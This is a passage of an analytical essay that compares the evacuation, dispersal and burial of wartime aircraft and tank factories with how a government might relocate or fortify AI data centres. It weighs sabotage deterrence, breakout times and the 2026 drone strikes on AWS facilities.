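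The share of lost output attributed to the blockade may be too high, because aircraft had first claim on scarce materials. The causes also overlapped, and the Survey wrote that Japan's economy was being "destroyed twice over". For example, if an engine plant lost half its machines in a move and half its steel to the blockade, either loss alone would have roughly halved its output, so reversing only one would have gained little.

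The earthquake was a smaller cause than the other three, at least nationally. The regional office reported very little damage to plants making anything other than airframes. It had an interest in playing the disaster down, but its claim fits what General Endo, the official in charge of aircraft production, found when he visited Mitsubishi's engine works on 9 December. Output was lower, which he attributed to the army's call-up of 4,000 workers. Such labour shortages were a further cause, which the steel and bombing figures leave out. Across industry, the share of working hours lost to absence, sickness, air-raid alerts and idleness rose from 20 percent in 1944 to over 40 percent in July 1945.

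Earlier dispersal would have saved some production in the spring of 1945, but the gain could not have lasted. By July, aluminium smelters were working at 9 percent of their 1944 peak, and the Survey judged that any higher rate of airframe production would have exhausted the remaining stocks.

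## What made some moves faster and cheaper than others

Factory 23 was building fighters in Novosibirsk within weeks of leaving Leningrad, while BMW gave up its tunnel in Alsace before it had made many engines there. The table below compares the cases. Decision lag starts at the invasion for Soviet plants, at the first damaging raid of 1943 on the firm or its industry for German ones, and at the loss of Saipan for Japanese ones. The letter after each figure shows how reliable it is. A means a dated wartime record or several sources that agree, B means a reasonable estimate or a claim by one interested party, and C means a figure that depends on a disputed baseline or a weak assumption. A dash means there is no usable figure.

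| Case | Decision lag | Receiving site | Time to first output | Time to recovery | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet combat aircraft, all plants | 14 weeks for most (B) | Related plants, unfinished buildings | No national break (A) | 10 months after the September peak (B) | 1 to 4 months' output, all causes (C) |
| Aircraft Factory 18 | 15 weeks (B) | Half-built aircraft plant | 10 weeks (B) | 4 months or more (C) | Under 2 months' output (C) |
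| Aircraft Factory 23 | 17 days or less (A) | Running aircraft works | Weeks (C) | No earlier rate | – |
| Tank Factory 183 | 82 days (A) | Works with empty halls | 14 weeks (A) | 7 to 8 months (C) | Over 2 months' output by end of 1941 (B) |
| Engine Factory 75 | 82 days (A) | Running tractor plant | 7 weeks or more (C) | – | – |
| Kirov works, tank shops | 65 days (A) | Running tractor plant | – | – | – |
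| Tank Factory 174 | 81 days (A) | Repair works, then a second works | 9 months (B) | Behind plan after 15 months (B) | – |
| German airframes | 6 months (B) | Mills, sheds, other spare buildings | No break (A) | About a month (C) | 1 to 2½ months' output (C) |
| Schweinfurt ball bearings | 2 months (A) | Smaller sites | No break (A) | 3 to 12 months (C) | – |
| V-2 rocket | Under a week (A) | Existing tunnels | 5 months (B) | No earlier rate | – |
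| Junkers engines | 6 months (C) | Existing tunnels | – | 4 months (B) | 3 months' output (C) |
| BMW engines | A year (B) | Railway tunnel, then scattered sites | Nothing significant in the tunnel (A) | At 53% after 9 months (B) | Over 3 months' output (B) |
| Daimler-Benz, Genshagen | A year (B) | Gypsum mine | – | At 58% in December 1944 (B) | 2½ months' output, with raid damage (C) |
| Böhme bearings | – | Finished quarry | 2 months (B) | – | – |
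| Copy of the Philips valve factory | – | Quarry under conversion | 11 months (B) | Never (A) | – |
| Forest plants | – | New wooden buildings | 2 to 6 months to build (B) | – | – |
| Kematen and the bunkers | – | New rock or concrete | Unfinished after 10 to 11 months (A) | Never (A) | – |
| Kawanishi | 3 to 7 months (C) | Schools, mills, tunnels | No break (B) | Never (A) | 20% of output (C) |
| Nakajima's institute | 9 months (A) | Schools, theatres, breweries | 3 months (B) | Never (A) | – |
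| Japanese aircraft, all plants | 7½ months (A) | Mostly unready sites | No national break (A) | Never (A) | Over 3 months' output, all causes (C) |

Where lost output can be expressed as months of normal production, the loss was one to four months, whether the plant recovered quickly or never did. The range is narrow partly because the figures for BMW and Daimler-Benz end in December 1944, when both were still losing engine output.

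### A site ready for the work

Packing up took little time. Workers at Aircraft Factory 31 in Taganrog dismantled their equipment in three days and had shipped it towards Tbilisi within seven, according to Kostyrchenko. At two plants in Zaporozhye, under artillery fire, dismantling took four days and shipping eleven, and the equipment filled almost 3,000 wagons. But some routes were as long as 5,000 kilometres, and some journeys lasted four months. Most of the difference between fast and slow moves therefore arose on the way or at the receiving site.

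Soviet officials usually sent aircraft plants to related factories or to new buildings where construction had stopped. The table supports that choice. Factories 18, 23, 75 and 183 went to places that already had halls or a running production line, and all but Factory 183 were producing within about ten weeks of the order. The V-2 works needed five months, but its managers were starting a new product in a hill previously used to store fuel.

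An existing site could still be a poor choice. BMW's tunnel was ready-made but lay in the path of an army. Factory 174 moved to a working repair shop to build a light tank that the government then cancelled. The amount of work moved also mattered, which is why Böhme started so much sooner than the valve factory near Minden.

A prepared site also helped a factory turn out its first product more than it helped restore production. The empty halls at Nizhny Tagil helped Factory 183 assemble tanks from parts from Kharkov, but they couldn't make up for the 84 percent of its workforce that never arrived.

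### Spare capacity and stored parts

Both Germany and the Soviet Union went into total war with plenty of slack. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) finds that output per worker in German munitions plants fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, and that output per hour in Soviet industry fell by about a fifth. Soviet aircraft plants introduced one to three hours of compulsory overtime in the first week of the war, which raised equipment use by 22 to 25 percent. This helped to produce the summer peak, so most plants had little slack left when they moved in October. German airframe plants could still add a second shift when they dispersed in 1944.

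I expect that difference explains much of why German output doubled while Soviet output fell by almost three-quarters, though the Soviet Union was also losing suppliers and territory.

Spare factory capacity was of little use without workers, parts and a finished design. Kawanishi's main works had room for a second shift but no one to staff it. The Air Ministry's most expensive engine plant, the Ostmark works in Vienna, covered about 3 million square feet but made only about 3,000 engines because of problems with the design, the programme and the management.

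Buffer stocks worked best for small, interchangeable parts. After the second Schweinfurt raid, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the German government confiscated all the bearings that makers, dealers and large users held, and rationed them as needed. The total was surprisingly large. Designers also removed up to 80 percent of the bearings from airframes.

Stocks of larger items ran out sooner. Engine makers tried to keep one month's supply in reserve, but BMW lost more than three months' output when it moved. Propeller-feathering mechanisms, which turn the blades edge-on to the wind, were critically short for several months after their maker moved from Hamburg to Marburg. Dispersal also tied up materials, since every new site needed its own supply.

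A firm could get the same protection by overlapping production at the old and new sites. Moscow's Factory 1 made two aircraft, the MiG-3 fighter and the Il-2. Managers planned to move the MiG line to Kuibyshev first and restart it there just as Il-2 production in Moscow ended. This needed no stockpile, but it needed enough warning to move in two stages. Factory 183 had a similar plan but had to abandon it when the front came too close.

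### Machines that come apart

Most of the plants in the table used equipment that a crew could unbolt and load onto a wagon, such as airframe jigs and machine tools. The heaviest items went last. In early November 1941, bulky forging and pressing equipment was almost all that remained of Moscow's aircraft industry.

Germany's synthetic oil plants, its main source of aviation fuel, were huge, connected chemical works whose equipment could not be split up. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944, before the raids of May, to 5,000 tons in September. After the May raids the government gave a commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, first claim on men and materials. He used as many as 350,000 workers to repair, disperse and bury the plants, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, but the dispersal and the underground works were unfinished when the war ended.

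Movable machines were clearly not enough on their own, as BMW's round trip to Alsace showed.

### Priority and fear

Geilenberg's failure and the concrete bunkers, on which thousands of prisoners died, also suggest that a state could not move everything just by giving the job absolute priority. Priority backed by coercion did speed up the V-2 works, with a similar loss of life, and it broke some bottlenecks in aircraft production. The Ruhr steelmakers were so afraid of Karl-Otto Saur from past dealings that a shortage of forgings for wing spars disappeared. Saur's staff also threatened to send plant managers to Dachau.

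These methods worked when the missing item existed somewhere and officials could redirect it, but they did much less when the limit was rock, concrete or skill. The Nazi party took over the Ostmark engine plant in 1944 without improving it. It took over many aircraft plants in March 1945, and the Survey judged that the party's managers "failed completely".

Forced labour doesn't explain which country did better, either. Harrison notes that by 1944, 3.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up a third of Germany's munitions workforce. Soviet arms plants relied on forced labour far less, yet they made more aircraft, tanks and guns over the whole war.

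Priority also helps less when too many plants have it. By the end of October 1941, Moscow's aircraft factories had sent off 10,791 wagons of equipment and needed about 7,000 more, while hundreds of other enterprises were leaving the region. Kawanishi had the same problem in 1945, when Japanese factories of every kind needed lorries at once.

### Railways, power and the return to large plants

A dispersed factory depends on railways every day because its parts travel between sites before assembly, whereas an evacuated factory depends heavily on them for a few months.

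The risk of delay grows quickly with the number of sites. Germany split each main aircraft plant into an average of 11 sites. If a fighter needs one delivery from each, and each delivery has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, all 11 arrive on time only 57 percent of the time, assuming delays are independent. With two suppliers for every part, the figure rises to 97 percent, but the firm needs about twice as many jigs and supervisors. Even 97 percent is optimistic, since one bombed rail junction can delay many deliveries at once.

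Dispersal worked in Germany as long as the trains ran. Germany's main maker of propellers and landing gear grew from one plant in 1934 to about 19 dispersed factories by 1945. Its output of propeller blades and wheels rose through the bombing and the moves, and fell seriously only when transport began to fail. Soviet aircraft output was already recovering in early 1942, despite a severe rail shortage. One likely reason is that the evacuated plants stayed large. Factories 1 and 18, which moved to Kuibyshev, built 23 percent of all Soviet aircraft from 1941 to 1945, including those built before the move.

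The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that dispersal "eventually defeated its own purpose" because it relied entirely on transport. That weakness and the mismatched parts Göring complained about pushed the industry towards single underground plants. The V-2 works had already consolidated underground. Its planners had meant only to assemble rockets there, but raids on suppliers led them to move most of the manufacturing there too.

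Moving underground removed some of these links, but plants such as the one in the Neckarelz mine still needed outside power and parts. Chemical plants could be just as dependent on outside supplies. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, lost its production because it relied on hydrogen from the oil works at Leuna.

### Orders that took longer than the moves

In several cases in the table, the government or firm took longer to decide on the move than to carry it out. German airframe makers waited six months for a general order, then spread to about 300 sites in roughly two months. Factory 18 waited 15 weeks for its order and delivered its first aircraft 10 weeks later. Nakajima's institute waited nine months, then finished an aircraft in three months. The main exceptions are the V-2, whose order came within a week, and Factory 174, which had to move twice.

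The German figure depends on the warning date chosen. The Survey thought Germany could no longer doubt the reach of Allied bombers after the November 1943 raid on Wiener Neustadt, near Vienna. Measured from that raid, the lag was under four months, still about twice as long as the moves took.

Delay did the most harm to the Kirov tank shops, because the evacuation order came too late for them to leave by rail. The harm to German airframe production is less clear, since the plants kept producing at their old sites while the move was delayed.

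Earlier plans did little to shorten these lags. The German study of 1942 went unused until the raids of February 1944, when firms used it to find sites. The ball-bearing industry also had a dispersal plan from 1942, but crews followed it only after the October 1943 raid, when they set up the rescued machines.

The Survey's reports differ on how quickly bearing output recovered, so it is unclear whether the plan saved time. The aircraft report says that output was "almost normal again in three months", while the summary report says it returned to its earlier level in the autumn of 1944. Both could be true if output nearly recovered that winter and later raids pushed it down again. In that case the plan may well have helped, but no one has compared the bearing industry with a similar one that had no plan.

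The Soviet Union had no comprehensive evacuation plan, and its officials wrote the rules as they went. On 5 July 1941 the government put the aircraft commissar, Aleksei Shakhurin, in charge of moving the industry, and within days it had rules for shipping and guarding the cargo. By October each Moscow aircraft plant had a loading schedule, production targets for the period of the move and a start date at its new site, and its director reported by telegraph every five days. The first output from Kuibyshev depended less on these procedures than on factory buildings that the government had decided to build in 1939, before it expected to evacuate anything.

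### The failures that left few records

More was written about plants that restarted quickly, because their managers wanted to tell the story. Plants that lost their machines on the way, or stood idle for a year, often appear only as an entry in a list. Some evacuated Soviet factories were still idle at the end of 1942, but the published histories seldom name them.

The table gives a sense of how much this could matter. Eight of its plants or firms had an earlier production rate to regain. Historians can estimate when Factories 18 and 183 and Junkers regained theirs, and the median recovery time for these three is about four months. BMW, Daimler-Benz and Kawanishi had not regained theirs when their figures end. If they count as slower than the first three, the median for all six is at least seven months. No one knows when Factory 75 or the Kirov tank shops recovered, and including them could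 raise the median further.

The bias is probably worst for the Soviet cases. In Germany, American investigators were looking for damage, so they recorded the problems at BMW and the Neckarelz mine in detail. But they could not reach the plants that had moved east, and some of those may have lost everything.

### Moving compared with staying

Moving a plant that the enemy was about to capture lost much less production than its monthly output would lead you to estimate. Factory 183 made about 500 fewer tanks by the end of 1941 than it would have made at its planned rate. But its deadline for evacuating everything was only ten days before Kharkov fell, so staying would have added about 70 tanks at most, and Germany would then have had the factory. Moscow is the opposite case, since the city held. The State Defence Committee later ordered 120 wagons of evacuated equipment back to Moscow, the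 surrounding region and Voronezh, according to the Presidential Library's *Military restructuring*, a tiny number compared with the wagons that had left.

The German comparison is harder, because workers could repair a bombed factory. The Survey concluded that staying would probably have lost at least as much output as dispersing. As a rough test using its figures, if dispersal and direct damage each caused about half of the total loss, this is true only if the raids would have destroyed at least twice as much output had the factories stayed.

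American bombers dropped about 12,200 tons on the aircraft industry between July 1943 and February 1944, and about 44,900 tons between March and December 1944, so nearly four-fifths of the tonnage fell after the dispersal order. If those later bombs had fallen on large, undivided plants, they could easily have doubled the damage. The Survey counted 130 targets, 83 of which were attacked more than once, although it cautioned that some of these attacks were far apart or followed a raid that had missed.

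The Leuna oil works stayed put under sustained attack. Repair crews had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but the Allies attacked it 22 times in all, and it averaged 9 percent of capacity until the end of the war. Aircraft plants might have fared better, since the Allies made them lower-priority targets from June 1944.

The comparison looks worse for the most expensive protection. German aircraft workers lost less than 5 percent of their time to air raids on average, so a tunnel that let them work through every alarm gained little unless bombs would otherwise have hit the plant.

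The harm done by lost production also depended on whether the air force could have used the aircraft. The Soviet army needed every aircraft in the autumn of 1941. But Japan's air forces gained aircraft in almost every month of the war and had about 10,400 at the surrender, more than half of them for suicide attacks. By then the average Japanese pilot had just over 100 hours of flying experience, and fuel for training was short. More aircraft from the old factories in 1945 would have added little to Japan's defence, so dispersal probably did less harm than the fall in output suggests.

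## What the wartime record suggests for AI data centres

A government that wanted to protect its AI data centres could, much like the planners of 1941 to 1945, move the equipment somewhere safer, split it among more sites or put it under rock. The wartime cases give a rough idea of how long each would take. The timing would also matter to rivals, because they can deter a state by threatening sabotage only if its sites stay exposed.

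### Deterrence that needs exposed sites

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that built it could dominate all others, and everyone would be in danger if the builders lost control of it. The paper argues that the great powers can already deter each other by threatening sabotage.

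Sabotage can start quietly, with spies reading developers' messages and insiders or hackers spoiling a training run. It can escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missiles, then to threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* says missile strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility of one adds force to the milder threats.

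Burying the data centres would make that less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could do it in time. They estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and insiders could still compromise it afterwards. Expanding it later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

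They still want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour that a rival was doing so could cause alarm. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also recommend inspections and building data centres far from cities.

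Such an exposure agreement holds only if the other parties can react before a cheat finishes burying a site. Suppose a rival needs one month to notice the construction, six to decide what to do and one to act. It would have plenty of time if burying a site took three years, but if it took six months, the site would be protected before the rival acted. A rival that foresaw this might strike at the first suspicion or start burying its own sites. The eight-month total is only an illustration, but the six months for deciding matches the time the German government took to order a general dispersal after the Regensburg raid.

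A long breakout time doesn't guarantee stability either. A site that takes years to dig is visible for years, and a rival that has decided to attack will want to strike before the roof is finished. The time helps only if both sides use it to inspect and negotiate.

Most critics of the proposal have doubted that a government would carry out the threat, given the risk of retaliation. Others, as in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about relying on missiles alone for deterrence. A 2026 quantitative model casts doubt on whether strikes would achieve enough even if a government ordered them.

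The model projects American and Chinese computing power with and without attacks, then estimates how much later each country would reach a given level of AI. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's AI hardware caused little delay, because the industry adds more computing power every year than the year before. Destroying the few factories that make advanced chips caused a peak delay almost ten times as long. Attacks on factories delayed the defender most when they came early, before it had installed the chips it needed. No attack in the last year before superintelligence set a country back by more than three years. The defender could recover much of the lost time by giving 90 percent of its surviving hardware to its leading project.

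These results assume that the defender keeps paying to rebuild under attack. Private investors might refuse, which would lengthen the delays unless the state paid instead. But if the model is roughly right, breakout time matters even more. An attacker that gains three years must be able to strike again when they end, and the second strike would be much harder if the defender could rebuild underground by then.

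### What a large AI site consists of

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The chips sit in cabinets called racks, and fast network links connect them so that thousands can work on the same model. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips. It is a little over two metres tall, covers about half a square metre and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

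Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside. The site also needs a substation or its own power plant, and usually diesel generators for emergencies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a frontier data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and the rest is for buildings, power and cooling equipment, labour and land.

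Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, meaning power for the computers alone. Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, although another Epoch AI page gives 1,246 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of the ranking's estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For comparison, the whole city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

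Abilene and Memphis show how long AI data centres take to build. Crews at Abilene started with bare land, while Elon Musk's company xAI moved into existing buildings in Memphis.

| Site | Starting point | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Land clearing, May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 | 16 months |
| Abilene | Same | 206 MW, December 2025 | 19 months |
| Abilene | Same | 412 MW, May 2026 | 24 months |
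| Abilene | Same | 824 MW, November 2026 | 29 months |
| Colossus 1 | Vacant appliance factory, 2024 | 100,000 chips | 122 days, by most accounts |
| Colossus 2 | Warehouse bought March 2025 | 200 MW, September 2025 | 6 months |
| Colossus 2 | Same | 946 MW, June 2026 | 15 months |

The Abilene dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which relies on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The start date for Colossus 2 comes from Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Its June 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's series on data centre power.

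The four-month build time claimed for Colossus 1 needs the same caution as wartime stories of quick restarts. xAI's *Our gigafactory* says that others had predicted 24 months and that the company finished in four. A newsletter article, *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, says the site came online in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it had only 35 MW on 11 August and reached 139 MW on 2 September. The July date probably marks when the first chips were switched on, which would make it the date of first output.

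Colossus 2 is a similar cautionary case. In the autumn of 2025 Bisnow reported that the site had secured enough power to deploy more than a gigawatt within the quarter. In January 2026 Epoch AI still put it at 239 MW, and it came close to a gigawatt only in June.

Growth is much faster once a site has power and trained crews. New Carlisle added 512 MW in the nine months to March 2026, and Abilene added 721 MW in the 13 months after its first building opened. Both sites grew by about 55 MW a month.

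### Machine tools, railways and spare capacity

Crews can unplug chips and take them away, as they could machine tools. Computing hardware makes up more than two-thirds of a site's cost but takes up little space. A gigawatt site needs at most 10,000 racks. At ten racks to a lorry, that would be 1,000 loads, compared with the 3,000 railway wagons that planners allotted to the Kharkov tank factory.

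But chips are more fragile than lathes. Bombs destroyed few of the machine tools at German engine plants, so crews could dig most of them out and restart production. Electronics exposed to fire and firefighting water are much harder to save.

AI data centres depend on the electric grid much as dispersed aircraft factories depended on railways. Neither network can be hidden, and damage at a single junction can stop work at many sites. A data centre is even more dependent, because it cannot stockpile computing the way an assembly plant stockpiles parts. If the grid fails, work stops when the generators run out of fuel.

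A site can reduce its dependence on the grid by generating its own power. An investor newsletter, *The Race for the Warm Shell*, reports that xAI trucked 35 mobile gas turbines to Colossus 1 to avoid waiting for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Turbines still need gas, so the site's weak point becomes the gas pipeline instead of the power line.

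Scattering the chips among several sites would also make the work depend on the connections between them. German workshops had to send wings and tails to one another by rail, and a training run split between data centres has to send data over network links. Epoch AI notes that these links add points of failure, though splitting the work lets a company use spare power wherever it finds some. In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that most companies would keep each training run at a single site for the next two years.

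The wartime counterpart of cooling is ventilation, which gave several underground plants serious trouble even though their machines produced very little heat by comparison.

German aircraft plants could use slack capacity by adding a second shift. Chips already run around the clock, so the nearest equivalent is to take them off other work. In the 2026 model, customers use 37 percent of the leading company's hardware, and a government could reassign that share to research. Those customers would be affected immediately. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that resells Amazon's cloud services, said in September that people don't realise "how scarce the compute capacity" is.

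### The drone strikes of March 2026

The only recent large-scale wartime evidence comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the power, including the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones had hit two AWS buildings in the Emirates directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby.

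AWS had already dispersed its buildings to some extent. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that one accident cannot stop them all. The region in the Emirates had three zones, and the attack badly impaired two of them, according to an AWS notice copied in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. The third kept working, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two. Separating the zones protects against fires and power cuts, which seldom strike two zones on the same day, but an enemy can choose to hit two at once.

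The forecasts of recovery grew steadily worse. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the status log of a database company that runs its service on AWS, records the changes:

| Date | Expected or actual state |
|---|---|
| 2 March | AWS expects recovery to take "at least a day" |
| 26 March | Databases in Bahrain cannot be modified and may not work normally |
| 1 April | Work in Bahrain has stopped, and customers cannot move it elsewhere |
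| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months |
| 3 September | MongoDB marks the incident resolved to tidy its status page, but the outage continues |

On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in one of the Emirates zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers in both countries lost data permanently. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

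Those six months are weak evidence of how quickly anyone could repair a data centre. The synthetic rubber plant at Huels returned to full production seven months after a heavy raid, but its owners were determined to rebuild on the same site. AWS had less reason to rush expensive equipment back into a war zone, and it could sell capacity in other regions.

Customers with copies of their data elsewhere recovered far sooner than the buildings did. AWS reported that most of them resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon said many were already running from other parts of the world.

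On 2 March, the software company Kong was moving its services from the Emirates to nearby Bahrain and expected to finish within hours, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Within a month, work in the Bahrain region had stopped too. BMW made a similar mistake in 1944, when it moved its engine plant to a tunnel in the path of an invading army.

These data centres ran ordinary cloud services for many customers, each of whom needed only a small share of another region's capacity. A company training a frontier model on hundreds of megawatts would have to find another site of that size that was idle or doing less important work.

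### Data centres already underground

Underground data centres exist but are a specialised niche. Miller (2026) describes several in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* and notes that most reuse caves, mines or military shelters. Most of the successful German moves also reused such sites.

The best known underground data centre is Pionen, which the Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs in a 1943 civil defence bunker about 100 feet below Stockholm. Diesel engines from German submarines supply its backup power. Bahnhof is now converting a Second World War bunker under Gothenburg. In Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data centre in a former limestone mine at Boyers. The mine stays at 53 to 55 degrees Fahrenheit all year, but only one road leads to it, which would make access difficult for thousands of builders.

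These places show that computers can work underground, but not that a frontier site can. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would raise problems well beyond those of the smaller existing sites. An underground server room of ordinary density has to remove about a tenth as much heat per rack as a frontier site.

The United Arab Emirates is considering underground sites for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

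### An estimate for 200 megawatts

Suppose a government orders the move of a site with 200 MW of IT power, about the size of the first two buildings at Abilene. At Epoch AI's typical cost, the site is worth $8.8 billion, including $6 billion of computing hardware. It has at most 2,000 racks, or 200 lorry loads at ten racks each. With cooling and other equipment, it needs 240 to 280 MW, depending on cooling efficiency.

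Packing and transport would take perhaps a month. Soviet crews could strip and ship an aircraft factory within days, but data centre crews would have to drain the coolant, label the cables and avoid damaging the equipment. The time needed after that depends on the destination.

Moving the data centre into an existing building with power would take an estimated four and a half to six months, including a month for transport. The lower figure assumes that crews prepare the hall while the racks are on the road, then install 200 MW at 55 MW a month, which takes just under four months. The upper figure uses the five months that Epoch AI allows between the completion of a roof and the start of operation. Wartime factories that moved to ready halls or running plants delivered their first products after roughly 7 to 14 weeks and were back at their old rate after about four to eight months.

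As a check, Colossus 2 took six months to go from the purchase of a warehouse to 200 MW, including bringing in power. Its chips were new, though, so they didn't have to be removed from another site first. The first racks could start much earlier. *The Race for the Warm Shell* reports that training at Colossus 1 started 19 days after the first rack arrived. With the same interval, training here would start about seven weeks after the order.

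The difficulty is finding a building with enough power. Few factories have 240 MW to spare, which is more than a quarter of San Diego's average use. The government would probably have to shut down an aluminium smelter, a steelworks or another data centre to free up that much.

A year is a sensible lower limit for building a data centre in an existing mine or tunnel. The V-2 works had an unusually good site and needed little power by today's standards, but it still took five months to deliver its first rockets and a year to reach its normal production rate.

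The government would also need a substation, a cooling plant on the surface, and cables and pipes into the hill. If these took 19 months, as long as the first 206 MW at Abilene took from bare ground, and installing the racks then took five more, the total would be two years. Abilene's 19 months include fitting racks, so this counts some of the installation work twice, but the extra time allows for the difficulty of working through a few entrances.

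**Newly dug space.** Germany completed almost no projects of this kind, so the best guide is Kematen, where builders opened 27,000 square feet in ten months. At Abilene's density, a 200 MW site would need about 970,000 square feet. Designers might cut that to a quarter by leaving the offices, generators and chillers outside. At Kematen's pace, one crew would need more than seven years to dig the smaller space. Five crews working at once would take 18 months, and fitting out the halls would take about another year, for a total of two and a half years.

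Hendrycks and colleagues give a time multiple of three to five, which suggests a longer period of about five to eight years when applied to the 19 months at Abilene. They give no worked example, so the multiple deserves only moderate weight. Modern excavating machines should also be faster than Kematen's crews.

| Destination | Wartime bracket | Estimate for 200 MW | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
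| Existing building with power | 7–14 weeks to first output, 4–8 months to the old rate | 4½–6 months | Everything |
| Existing mine or tunnel | 5 months to first output, a year to the old rate | 1–2 years | Power supply, cooling plant, entrances |
| Newly dug space | Unfinished after 10–11 months | 2½–8 years | Power supply, cooling plant, entrances |

Moving the chips would mean losing about three months of computing in each case, as long as the old site kept running until the new one was ready. The loss consists of one month on the road plus, on average, half of the installation period, and it falls within the wartime range of one to four months' output. Moving a few racks at a time, as Moscow's Factory 1 planned to do with its fighter line, would reduce the loss, because each rack would be off only while it travelled.

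Moving a full gigawatt would take longer. Colossus 2 took 15 months from the purchase of its warehouse to reach 946 MW, so a year or more is likely even in an existing building. Hardly any mines would be big enough. Germany's finished underground space in January 1945, including Nordhausen, totalled about 300,000 square metres, which would hold about 665 MW at Abilene's density.

### Could a gigawatt fit inside the Mittelwerk?

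The Nordhausen tunnels had about 1.2 million square feet of floor, so one gigawatt spread over them would be 833 watts per square foot. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gives a planned total of 4 million square feet for Abilene, or 206 watts of IT power per square foot. To hold one gigawatt, the tunnels would have to run at four times that density.

Ten thousand racks would cover about 54,000 square feet, or less than 5 percent of the floor. Fitting the aisles, cables, pumps and electrical equipment into the rest would be tight but might be possible.

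Air could not carry away the heat. If air entered through one main tunnel and left through the other, warming by 15 degrees Celsius, removing a gigawatt would take about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second. If the tunnels were as high as they were wide (35 feet), that air would have to move at more than 480 metres a second, faster than sound. Even 200 MW would need a wind of about 350 kilometres an hour.

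Water could carry the heat out. Removing a gigawatt would take about 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees. Ten pipes a metre across could bring that in, and another ten could take it out. A 200 MW site would need two pipes each way. Either site would still need a river or a large cooling plant in the open to absorb or release the heat. A tower that removed 200 MW by evaporation alone would use roughly 7,000 tonnes of water a day.

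A raid could therefore stop a buried data centre without damaging the machines inside, just as one could stop the engine plant in the Neckarelz mine. The chips, which are two-thirds of the investment, would survive. But an attacker who wanted only to stop a training run could hit the chillers and the substation, and hit them again after each repair.

### Breakout time compared with a rival's reaction

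Wartime governments and firms mostly took two to nine months to order a move after the first clear warning. Deciding to attack a nuclear-armed rival would surely be harder than deciding to move their own factories. If a modern government took about as long to respond to a broken exposure agreement, it could act before a mine was ready but might be too late to stop a move between existing buildings.

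Scattering the chips would protect them only by hiding them or multiplying the targets. In the 2026 model, a serious attack already had several dozen targets, so scattering would mostly make a difficult attack harder. An exposure agreement that banned underground sites would cover burial, which is slow enough to leave time to react, but not scattering, which is quicker. To cover both, the agreement would have to limit how far a state could spread its chips or require the state to declare where they are.

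A government might also leave its old chips where they are and send only new ones to protected sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In an industry growing that fast, a state with protected space ready could protect most of its computing power in a year or two and lose almost no computing in the process. German aircraft makers could not do this because most of the machine tools they would ever use already existed.

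### Where the comparison breaks down

Three differences affect the estimate. A state can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to a distant site without moving hardware. This greatly shortens the time needed to keep an existing AI in use, but not the time needed to train a new one. Power equipment and even whole server rooms now come in factory-made containers, which would shorten the estimate for surface sites. Giga, which sells such equipment, claims to get sites powered in as little as six to eight months. A large site's power use is hard to disguise because chillers, generators and substations show up in satellite images, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. A move meant to hide the chips would therefore take longer than the estimate, if it worked at all.

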